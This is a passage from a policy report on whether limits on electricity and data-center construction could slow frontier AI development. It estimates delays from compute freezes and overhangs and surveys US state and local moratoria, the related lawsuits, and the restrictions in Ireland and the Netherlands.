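|---|---|---|
| Compute stays frozen | 6 months | 5 months |
| Electricity stays frozen, chips become 40% more efficient | 4.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Compute stays frozen, methods improve at half speed | 9 months | 8.5 months |
| Electricity stays frozen, chips become 40% more efficient, methods improve at half speed | 7.5 months | 7 months |
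| Exempt sites supply half the usual growth of compute | 3 months | 2.5 months |

The exemption in the last row matters because most proposals for a moratorium spare existing sites, and some would probably spare unfinished ones too. A gigawatt data center takes up to two years to build, so nearly all the large sites that will open in the next 12 months are already under construction. If a one-year ban exempted them, developers might notice little in the first year. The shortfall would come later, when the sites they would have started during the ban would have opened. By then they would have had time to find power elsewhere or put denser hardware in the exempt buildings. This is one reason to take seriously the forecast that a year without new construction would delay AI progress by only months.

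In the first row, the delay is the length of the freeze multiplied by compute's share of progress. Other estimates of that share give similar results. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum essay, attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to more training compute and spending on data. A one-year freeze would then delay progress by at most about 2.5 to 5 months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. If frontier methods improved that fast, the delay would be only 2.5 to 3.5 months. But a company catching up can copy what others have learned, so this rate probably overstates progress at the frontier.

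Growth in compute is uncertain too. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and using that rate lowers the figure in the first row by about half a month. The leading developers could also keep growing under a freeze on the world's total, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. Even with the AI labs inside Google and Meta included, the share was probably under half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A developer that doubled its share by outbidding other users would gain as much compute as it would from seven months of normal growth. It could do this only once or twice before it ran out of other users to displace.

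Outsiders are unlikely to be able to measure the rate of algorithmic progress precisely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, all of which put it at three- to fourfold a year, and questions what they measure. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR, with unusually good access to Anthropic, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation anyway.

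### Do better methods need more compute?

The first two rows of the table assume that methods keep improving at the usual speed while compute stays constant. That may be wrong, because some methods bring large gains only in large training runs, and researchers may need large experiments to discover them.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, most of them at MIT FutureTech, tested how gains from algorithmic improvements depend on scale. They removed one improvement at a time from a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested changes since the LSTM, an older type of network, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual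 gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's efficiency advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they estimate that the switch to Transformers increased efficiency 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data increased it another 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including those caused by energy shortages or regulation, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

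If a freeze removed 88% of algorithmic progress, one lasting a year would delay AI progress by about 11 months. That is close to the longest delay a one-year freeze could cause, and the evidence for the 88% figure is thin. The largest networks in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), a tiny fraction of a frontier model's. The long extrapolation to 2023 is sensitive to small errors in the measured trends. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since.

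Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the effect over a single year is probably small. The Transformer looks so valuable in hindsight because compute grew enormously after its invention, but a company that compares this year's model with last year's sees only one year of that growth. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new methods look about three times as efficient. If compute had been frozen at 10²⁵ operations, the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the new ones, a 2.5-fold gain instead of a threefold one. In the delay model, that change lengthens a 6-month delay to about 7 months.

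However, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), the most direct evidence on the compute needed for discovery, concludes that caps on compute alone would probably not "dramatically slow" algorithmic progress. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimated the compute used in the original research on each. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or with only eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no training, though some of those needed many chips for short tests. Barnett works at MIRI and thinks giving up some speed for safety is likely worth it, so his conclusion about caps runs against his own preference.

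An innovation can take little computing to find even if its full value appears only in much larger runs. The Transformer's inventors, for example, used eight chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations for all the experiments in their paper. One of today's GB200 racks, running at 30% of its peak speed, could do that much computing in about six minutes.

However, Barnett counted the published experiments that worked, and left out the failures and most of the later tests at scale. An improvement that looks modest in a small model may prove very valuable in a large one, and researchers with little compute might discard it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago group, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. In its own experiments, reported in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the group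 still found gains of up to 3.5-fold from improvements that work at any scale. The group expects hardware restrictions to slow progress but not stop it.

Some of the gains come from better training data rather than better networks. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply to about 1.9-fold a year, well below the usual estimates for larger models. Patel and Han think the new designs were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible. A freeze would make work on such designs less useful, but researchers could still filter data and test it on small models.

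Experiments are also getting larger. Barnett found that the number of operations used to develop a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a laboratory with fixed compute could run only 40% as many typical experiments after one year, or 56% if its chips became 40% more efficient. By 2028 the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett accepts that caps near that level might slow progress. But researchers short of compute would also abandon weak ideas sooner and look for methods that need less compute to test.

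AI systems that do research could loosen this constraint, but they need compute too. McCandlish expects that progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow, because AI is taking over more of the work on algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI currently makes engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because experiments still have to wait for compute.

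The evidence fits a partial slowdown better than either extreme. If methods improved a quarter more slowly during a one-year freeze on compute, the delay would be about 6.5 to 7.5 months. If they improved at half speed, it would be about 9 months. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also concludes that if many methods become valuable only as compute grows, restricting algorithmic research while compute keeps growing is likely to be ineffective, which favors limits on compute.

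### Which uses a company would cut

A company short of power would decide for itself which work to cut. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each take roughly a third, which suggests that about two thirds of a frontier developer's compute goes to research and development. If a tenth of that goes to final training runs, the company uses about 33% of its compute for customers, 60% for experiments and other research, and 7% for final runs. These are shares of spending and only roughly match shares of power, since experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

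Suppose an emergency cut takes away half of the company's electricity. If it protected its customers and its final runs, it would have 10% of its original compute left for experiments, which would reduce the compute for experiments by more than 80%. If it dropped all its customers instead, it could keep three quarters of its research compute. In either case, it could easily protect the largest runs because they use a small part of the total.

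Customers bring in the money that pays for new chips, so AI companies have a strong reason to keep serving them. Epoch AI has found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so a shortage would let companies raise prices. They could also restrict free accounts or steer users to smaller models before turning away customers who pay well. Google and Meta have other large businesses and could afford to sacrifice AI revenue for research longer than a company that depends on subscriptions.

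New chips make the choice between serving customers and doing research less severe. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because hardware has improved faster at running agents than at plain arithmetic. Each unit of raw compute could therefore serve about 1.8 times as much agent use. A company that kept its service to customers at the same level could move some of the saved compute into research, although it would have to refuse a lot of new business.

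The timing of a slowdown would depend on what companies cut. If they maintain service to customers and cut experiments, the next model may arrive on schedule because researchers have already found the methods for it. Progress would slow a generation later, when fewer new methods are ready. If companies cut service to customers instead, users would notice immediately and frontier development might hardly slow at first, though lower revenue could reduce investment later. Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between development and serving customers, because it makes a model produce huge numbers of answers, which uses chips in much the same way.

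Safety research could also lose compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, breaks down the company's research. Safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and research done by AI systems took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A company could protect or even double so small a share during a shortage, but a power limit would not require it to, and a company racing its competitors might cut safety work along with everything else. Anthropic said it would expect the figures to shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace.

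### The compute overhang

A common objection to pausing AI is that it creates a compute overhang, a buildup of unused potential for progress. During the pause, researchers keep finding better methods, factories keep making chips, and utilities keep building power plants. When the limit ends, developers use all of these at once. Critics fear that this would turn a year of gradual progress into a sudden jump, leaving safety researchers and regulators without the intermediate models they would have studied.

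Suppose, in the delay model, that compute stays frozen for a year while chip factories deliver as usual and buyers store every chip. When the limit ends, compute jumps 3.3-fold as soon as the owners can plug the chips in. This erases the loss of 0.52 and returns progress to the path it would have followed without the limit. The lasting delay shrinks from five or six months to the time needed to install the hardware and train a model on it.

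To overshoot that path, developers would need more chips or better methods than they would otherwise have. A limit could lead to better methods. Lorica reports that Anthropic is concerned that limiting the first stage of training would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, despite its safety problems, and give them time to find better ways to train. Barnett also thinks scarcity could encourage innovations that need less compute. If a one-year freeze raised algorithmic progress from threefold to fourfold, and all the stored chips then came into use, development would end up about a month and a half ahead of where it would have been without the freeze.

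A power limit should create less of an overhang in methods than a ban on training would. Existing data centers keep running, so developers can use most new methods as soon as they find them. The exceptions are methods that become much more valuable at larger scale. In another of Davidson's invented examples, an improvement gives a 1.1-fold gain in a small run and a fourfold gain in a very large one. Researchers who found such a method during a freeze would get most of its benefit only when compute grew again. But if they needed a large experiment to recognize its value, they might not find it until the limit ended.

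The chip overhang would probably be worst after a short pause with a fixed end date, because hardware would pile up only if somebody paid for it. A company might store chips for six months if it knew when the limit would end. But after a year in storage, a $3 million GB200 rack competes with newer racks that do much more computing per watt, and owners want the newest chips when power is scarce. If the limit had no end date, buyers would probably cancel orders, and manufacturers would switch to other products and put off new factories. Because chip factories take years to build, a long limit could leave developers with fewer chips even after the government lifted it.

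Electrical equipment could also add to the overhang. If data centers stopped ordering transformers for a year, manufacturers could work through their backlog, and developers would face shorter waits afterwards. Grid operators could catch up on connection studies. The effect on new power plants is harder to predict, because a utility that loses its expected customers may cancel a plant or sell the electricity to others.

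A government that controls grid connections can reduce the jump by releasing a fixed number of gigawatts each year instead of lifting the whole limit at once. It could also allow slow growth from the start, which would leave less hardware in storage. Developers with warehouses full of chips would press for a faster release, and the agency in charge would need the legal authority to keep refusing them.

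## Legal powers to withhold electricity, and the pauses tried so far

No US agency has the authority to limit the total electricity AI developers use. But many bodies can stop or delay an individual data center, and a developer usually needs approval from most of them before a site can draw power. Each body works under its own law and has its own grounds for refusing.

### Who can stop a project, and for what reasons

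The table follows a typical project from the purchase of land to live power.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they may consider |
|---|---|---|
| Land use | City or county | Noise, traffic, water supply, fit with neighboring land |
| Environmental permits | State environmental agency | Wetlands, water, air quality and, in some states, a wider review that includes energy use |
| Electric service | Utility, under a state commission | Whether the local grid can carry the load, who pays for upgrades, fair rates |
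| Transmission study | Regional grid operator | Reliability of the wider network, upgrades it needs |
| Transmission rules | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Whether rates and terms are reasonable and free of undue discrimination |
| On-site power plant | State or local air agency, under federal law | Emissions and the equipment to control them |

Cities and counties get their zoning powers from the state, and some states give counties very little. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, twice declined to pause data center applications after hearing doubts about their legal authority, according to Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026). State environmental agencies have more discretion, but only over some permits. They must issue a "ministerial" permit if the application meets fixed rules, but they can attach conditions to a "discretionary" permit or refuse it.

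Utilities generally have a duty to serve the customers in their territory. A utility can make a data center wait until the grid is ready, and can charge it for the upgrades, but it normally cannot refuse service because it disapproves of how the electricity will be used.

The federal regulator, FERC, could make transmission easier or harder to obtain, but it could not simply forbid a data center. In June 2026 it claimed exclusive authority over interstate transmission service for large users, including the studies that determine which upgrades they need. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026) explains that FERC left the states in charge of the terms of retail sales, the choice of who may sell electricity, and the siting and construction of data centers.

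Air agencies apply an unusually broad test in places that fail federal air quality standards. The Clean Air Act requires the developer of a major new source of pollution there, such as a power plant, to show that its benefits significantly outweigh its environmental and social costs. But the law refers to costs that result from the plant's location, construction or modification, so an agency would struggle to count the dangers of an AI model trained with the plant's electricity.

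None of these bodies can normally give slowing AI as a reason for withholding electricity. Some utility laws require regulators to serve the "public interest", but the Supreme Court held in 1976 that this phrase takes its meaning from the purposes of the law that contains it, and does not let a regulator promote the public welfare in general. The NAACP had brought the case, arguing that the federal power regulator could act against job discrimination at utilities.

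An official who worried about AI could still refuse a project for an ordinary reason, if the evidence supported it. The Supreme Court allowed something similar in 1983, when it upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants. Federal law reserved the regulation of nuclear safety for the federal government, but California had given an economic reason, the unknown cost of disposing of nuclear waste, and the Court declined to look for a hidden safety motive.

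When electricity is refused for a reason other than the pace of AI, the developer can remove that reason. For example, someone can pay to upgrade an overloaded power line, or the developer can change its cooling system to address concerns about water use. A legislature would have to pass a law to make the pace of AI itself a ground for refusal.

### Rationing without refusal

Regulators have developed several ways to manage large users without turning them away. One is a special tariff, which sets prices and contract terms for customers above a certain size. The utility AEP Ohio stopped signing new data center contracts in central Ohio in 2023. In July 2025 the state's utility commission replaced that pause with a tariff for new data centers above 25 MW. These data centers must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years.

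Data center requests to AEP Ohio then fell from more than 30 GW to about 13 GW. Most of the requests that disappeared were probably speculative, so the tariff may have stopped much less construction than the drop suggests. Virginia's commission has approved a similar rate class for Dominion Energy's largest customers, starting in January 2027. These long commitments favor companies with plenty of money, including most frontier developers.

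Texas has gone further with emergency cuts. Its main grid lies largely outside FERC's authority, so the state writes its own rules. In 2025 it passed Senate Bill 6, which covers customers with demand of 75 MW or more. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for a connection study and disclose whether they have filed a duplicate request elsewhere in Texas. Large customers that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them when a shortage forces blackouts. The grid operator, ERCOT, can also order them to cut demand or switch to backup generators during an emergency. State regulators approved a first version of the new connection process in June 2026.

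Senate Bill 6 requires something close to the "kill switch" that Ulrik Horn wanted for AI safety, but allows its use only in a grid emergency. Emergency cuts would hardly slow AI, because a site without power for 100 hours a year would lose 1.1% of its computing time, and a training run can resume from its last saved copy. Agreeing to such cuts, known as flexible demand, can even speed up AI development if a utility connects the site earlier in return.

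Federal policy also aims to connect large electricity users to the grid faster. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy asked FERC to consider rules for their timely connection. FERC responded on 18 June 2026 by ordering the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or change their rules. The orders did not change any operator's tariff or prescribe new rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, judged that FERC had stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted.

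PJM, the largest of these operators, had already proposed a measure that resembled a power limit, under which it would curtail large users that did not bring matching new generation. On 9 October FERC rejected most of the plan because the curtailment rules intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). A regional operator that tried to cut off data centers to slow AI would face the same two objections and would lack PJM's argument about reliability.

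The grid operators filed new proposals on 16 November. Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM now wants to study large users and power plants together in a one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand, new generation supplied by the customer, and clearer costs. If the one-year review works as PJM hopes, data centers in its region will get power sooner.

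### New York's pause

New York has the only statewide pause so far. Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on 14 July 2026. It requires the state's environmental agency to stop processing discretionary permits for data centers that can draw 50 MW or more, including expansions of existing ones. The order does not cut off anyone's electricity or require utilities to refuse connections.

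The order has wide exemptions. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), it exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or specified kinds of research, as well as any project whose application the agency had accepted as complete before 14 July. The order also doesn't cover local government permits, so a data center of any size can go ahead if it needs no discretionary permit from the state agency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) predicts that this gap will become one of the most important issues for developers with projects under way.

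The order has no fixed end date, although Hochul has described the pause as lasting about a year. The order runs until the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, finishes a statewide environmental study. The study must cover energy demand, water use and quality, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. The department must also hold a technical conference on grid connections by 31 December 2026 and publish proposals by 12 February 2027. A separate review will examine whether the state's water rules suit data centers.

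Collecting the facts may take much of that time, because detailed figures for the water and energy use of individual sites are often unavailable or inconsistent. In Randolph (2026), *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*, Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, called data and transparency "the hardest part". None of the study's required topics concerns AI capabilities, so if it found that data centers could expand without harming the grid or their neighbors, the state would have no reason left under the order to hold them back.

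New York's moratorium probably has only a small effect on frontier AI. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the halted projects at $10 billion. A gigawatt of GB200 racks costs about $15 billion, so if the $10 billion includes computing hardware, it would pay for less than 0.7 GW. That is about 3% of the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add this year. If the figure covers only land and buildings, the lost capacity could be larger.

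The order cites nearly 12 GW of data center requests in New York's connection queue in May 2026, but the Texas queue shows that such requests can mean little. Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* notes that New York also has few very large sites compared with Virginia and Texas.

New York's legislature passed a stricter measure, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on 4 June. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would put a one-year pause on certain permits for sites of 20 MW or more. It would also create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers and require a public hearing before future permits. A member of Hochul's staff called the bill complicated and said the executive order was the fastest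 way to act.

A site just under either threshold could still complete a large training run. With GB200 racks, a site just under 50 MW could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks, and one just under 20 MW in about 15 weeks.

Hochul has since added transparency, safety and incident reporting requirements for data center developers and operators, according to a September report, *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026). She won re-election in November, and campaigners immediately asked her to sign the legislature's bill. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez spoke at a rally on the issue on 2 December. The bill had not yet reached Hochul, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

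### Maine's veto and the bill in Congress

Maine nearly acted before New York. Its bill, LD 307, would have paused data centers of 20 MW or more until November 2027. Both chambers passed it in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it had no exemption for a project planned in the town of Jay. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) lists the bills in other states as of June. Georgia's bill would stop local governments from permitting data centers until December 2028, and Maryland's would prohibit both permits and construction.

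*‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that legislators in 15 states had introduced such bills by July, but that only those in Maine and New York passed the legislature. Maine's bill failed because of a single project. A governor can support a pause in principle and still want to keep a particular investment, especially in a town that needs jobs.

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill in Congress would impose a nationwide freeze, which would avoid some of these local bargains. The freeze has no end date and would last until there are national safeguards on AI safety, workers' share of the gains, electricity prices and local harm. Congress would probably have to pass further laws to create those safeguards before building could resume. A divided Congress could leave the freeze in place for years, or repeal it without creating the safeguards.

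Unlike New York's order, the federal bill makes the dangers of AI a reason for the restriction. If it became law, officials would not have to justify a refusal by citing a weak power line or a water shortage. Congress also has clear authority over interstate commerce, so a national freeze would be easier to defend in court than state rules with the same purpose.

The bill's one important new supporter since March is Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for energy, who endorsed a federal moratorium in June. Sanders told POLITICO in July that people increasingly wanted to slow AI down because of its effects on jobs, privacy and children, "and existential threats as well". But congressional Democrats as a whole have not taken up the idea, and Representative Josh Gottheimer, like Pallone a New Jersey Democrat, said it would hand AI over to China.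 Most Republicans prefer the voluntary pledges on power supply that technology companies made in March.

### How many local governments have acted

Local governments have moved faster than the states. A local moratorium typically lasts 6 to 12 months while officials write permanent rules. Prince George's County, Maryland, paused new data centers for six months in September 2025. In Groton, Connecticut, a one-year pause on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet led to a permanent ban on those larger than 12,500, according to AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported in August that most of the recent measures are pauses rather than outright bans.

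Published counts of moratoria differ widely because they include different things. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) inventories moratoria across several industries. Duane Morris' *Local Governments Push Back Against Data Center Development* gives a much lower figure from the Bipartisan Policy Center, which counted only data center moratoria. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reports a National League of Cities count that includes failed attempts. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites the news outlet Heatmap, whose total includes laws that only restrict data centers. The most recent count, in *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026), draws on a later version of Bommarito's inventory.

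| Date in 2026 | Compiler | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Bommarito | 222, with 148 in force | Pauses on data centers, solar, wind, battery storage and cryptocurrency mining |
| July | Bipartisan Policy Center | 54 | Local data center moratoria |
| August | National League of Cities | at least 76 | Local governments that tried to adopt a pause or ban, most of them successfully |
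| August | Heatmap | more than 530 | Local laws that ban or restrict data centers |
| October | *Data Center Constructions in the United States* | 617 | Restrictions since 2017 that name data centers and have a known date |

The October study found restrictions of some kind in 445 counties, about 14% of the 3,222 it covers. That figure includes counties where only one town acted, and some of the restrictions have expired, so it is not a count of counties closed to data centers.

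On 3 November 2026, voters favored limiting data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers.

### Lawsuits and federal intervention

One of those ballot measures led to a lawsuit within days. About 80% of voters in Trenton, Ohio, chose to ban data centers that need more than 25 MW. The real estate company Prologis was already building a 250 MW data center there under city permits from 2025, and says it has spent more than $42 million. It sued in federal court, arguing that the ban is unconstitutional and that the city cannot apply it to an already approved project.

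Prologis relies on the doctrine of vested rights. In many states, a city cannot change the rules for a project once the developer holds a valid permit and has spent substantial money relying on it. North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the developer of a planned 750 MW site in Chatham County, North Carolina, makes a similar claim against a 12-month moratorium, citing an $11 million investment. Some officials avoid the problem by exempting earlier applications. In November planners in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, approved a data center under the city's old zoning code because the developers had applied before the rules changed.

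Other developers argue that moratoria single out their projects and so violate their constitutional right to due process, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*. To win a due process claim, a developer normally has to show it had a protected property interest. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed one such case partly because the developer was inconsistent about which kind of interest it claimed, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The developer may file again.

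A developer could also argue that a moratorium takes its property without compensation. That argument would be hard to win against a short pause. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and told courts to weigh the circumstances of each case. A freeze with no end date would be easier to challenge.

State law may be a bigger obstacle for local governments than the Constitution. Logan County, Illinois, adopted a 12-month moratorium on data centers in May 2026, but the local state's attorney soon declared it invalid. By July the county was preparing to reconsider a $5 billion data center (Olsen, 2026, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*). *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats* (Arauz Peña, 2026) describes developers making similar legal threats in Texas, where small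 counties can rarely afford a long case.

New York's order may also be challenged in court. Nobody had sued when Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) appeared in July, but the law firm thought lawsuits were likely. Possible issues include vested rights and whether the governor can suspend permit processing by executive action. A statute such as the legislature's bill would at least remove the second issue.

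The federal government has so far left most of these local and state powers alone. FERC's chairwoman, Laura Swett, said the June orders did not intrude on states' authority over power plant sites or retail electricity terms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*. Under President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, officials drafting a federal law to override state AI rules may not propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

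That exception gives limits on electricity a legal advantage over rules on AI models. If Congress overrode state rules on AI models but followed the order's approach to data centers, a state might still be able to refuse to allow a data center even though it could no longer regulate the training done there. The 1983 nuclear case suggests that a state could defend such a refusal on economic grounds. Congress could override this authority too at any time, and a serious attempt to slow AI through state permits would give it a reason to do so.

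### Ireland and the Netherlands

Two European countries have had restrictions long enough to show results. In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told grid companies to judge applications from new data centers by their location, their ability to generate their own electricity, and their willingness to cut demand. The national grid operator then said that new connections in the Dublin area were unlikely before 2028.

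Electricity use kept growing because many data centers already had contracts, so their owners could keep filling existing buildings and drawing more of the power they had reserved. According to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, data centers used 14% of the country's metered electricity in 2021 and 22% in 2024. A US freeze that spared existing contracts would probably take just as long to affect total consumption.

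In December 2025, the Irish regulator replaced the near-freeze with conditions. New data centers must provide generation or storage that matches their demand, on site or nearby, and must eventually cover 80% of their annual use with new Irish renewable power. These conditions protect the grid, but they allow companies that can afford to meet them to resume building.

The Netherlands restricted data centers by size instead. Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer paused new data centers for about a year from July 2019. In February 2022 the national government imposed a nine-month freeze on sites that both covered more than 10 hectares and needed at least 70 MW. Protests over a campus that Meta planned at Zeewolde had made such sites a national issue, and Meta abandoned the plan that year. A permanent rule followed in 2024, with exceptions for two northern areas where Google and Microsoft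 already had large data centers.

The Dutch limits helped stop at least one very large project from going ahead as planned, though local politics mattered as much as the freeze. The ban covered only sites that met both size thresholds, 70 MW and 10 hectares, so it suits the sprawling data centers of its time better than recent AI hardware. About 360 GB200 racks would use 70 MW but fit in a small fraction of 10 hectares.

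### How much construction the pauses have stopped

Counts of blocked projects are even less reliable than counts of moratoria. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) credits more than 100 local governments with blocking or delaying $64 billion in projects, as of August 2026. The $64 billion total appears to be one published in 2025 by Data Center Watch, a research project of the security firm 10a Labs. Most of the local bans came later, so they cannot have blocked or delayed those projects.

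Data Center Watch's total consisted of $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion (72%) in delayed ones. It counted data centers that residents had opposed, but opposition is only one possible cause of a delay. A data center that opens six months late is also very different from one that is never built.

Cancellations are a better measure. Heatmap recorded at least 25 canceled data center projects in 2025, and nearly 100 that faced some opposition. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* lists 2,191 proposed projects from 2017 to October 2026, grouping the phases of each campus together. The 25 cancellations would be about 1% of that list, although the two sources cover different periods and may define projects differently. Cancellations are probably higher in 2026, because many more restrictions are now in force.

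None of these headline totals separates AI data centers from ones used for streaming or banking, or shows how many delayed projects opened later. The largest projects are the most likely to serve AI, so a count of projects could understate the effect on compute. Some canceled projects reappear in a neighboring county, so the national loss would be smaller than the local one.

If all the pauses together removed a tenth of one year's growth in a leading developer's compute, that compute would grow 3.07-fold instead of 3.3-fold. Under the delay model from the previous section, the developer would then fall behind by 9 to 11 days. Removing half of the growth would delay it by two and a half to three months, but no state or local pause so far has come close to removing that much.

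## Getting power without a large grid connection

A developer that cannot get a large grid connection has three main ways to add computing power without leaving the country. It can generate electricity at the data center, promise to draw less when the grid is strained so that a utility can connect it sooner, or spread the work over several smaller sites that are each easier to supply. Connection queues last six years or more in key markets, according to S&P Global, so developers have pursued all three even where no government limits their power.

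### Power plants at the data center

Most on-site generation burns natural gas. In a gas turbine, hot gas from the burning fuel spins a shaft connected to a generator. A simple-cycle plant does only this, while a combined-cycle plant also uses the waste heat to make steam for a second turbine, so it needs less fuel but takes longer to build. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) gives 18 to 24 months from order to operation for smaller simple-cycle turbines and 36 to 48 months for large combined-cycle ones. AI companies are turning to simple-cycle turbines adapted from jet engines. Some of these cost over 50% more than combined-cycle plants, but they let a developer switch on its chips a year or two earlier.

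A developer may also have to wait for gas turbines. Three companies make about 85% of the world's supply, and one of them, GE Vernova, already had orders into 2028 when the essay appeared. GE Vernova planned to make 20 GW of turbines a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028. Siemens Energy planned to increase its production from 22 GW a year to more than 30 GW. Under these plans, the two companies would make a total of more than 200 GW of turbines by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that AI in the US will need 100 GW that year if demand grows aggressively.

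Many of those turbines will go to other countries. US customers provided about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens Energy's. If turbine deliveries followed the same proportions, the two companies would send roughly 70 GW to the United States between 2026 and 2030. Grid planners would count on only about 80% of that capacity at times of peak demand. AI developers would have to outbid other American buyers for most of the 70 GW, or outbid foreign buyers to bring more turbines to the United States.

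Piston engines and fuel cells also run on gas. Engines come in small units, so a developer can add a few megawatts at a time. Fuel cells produce electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning the gas, so they emit far less of the nitrogen oxides that cause smog. This can make an air permit easier to get. Supply is still modest. Bloom Energy, the best-known American maker of fuel cells, planned in 2025 to double its factory capacity to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. That is about a tenth of the data center capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add this year.

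Solar panels with batteries need no turbines and little or no gas. Epoch AI describes a proposal for separate small grids of 100 MW to 1 GW, each with solar panels, batteries and some gas backup, that developers could build in about two years. The US Southwest has room for more than 1,000 GW of them, according to the proposal. The main drawback is that they need a lot of land. A gigawatt of panels covers about 30 square kilometers, and because panels produce nothing at night, Epoch AI counts only a fifth of their capacity as usable by data centers. A 1 GW data center would therefore need about 150 square kilometers of panels, two and a half times the area of Manhattan. A training run of 10²⁶ operations on recent chips needs 21 MW, which would take only about 3 square kilometers.

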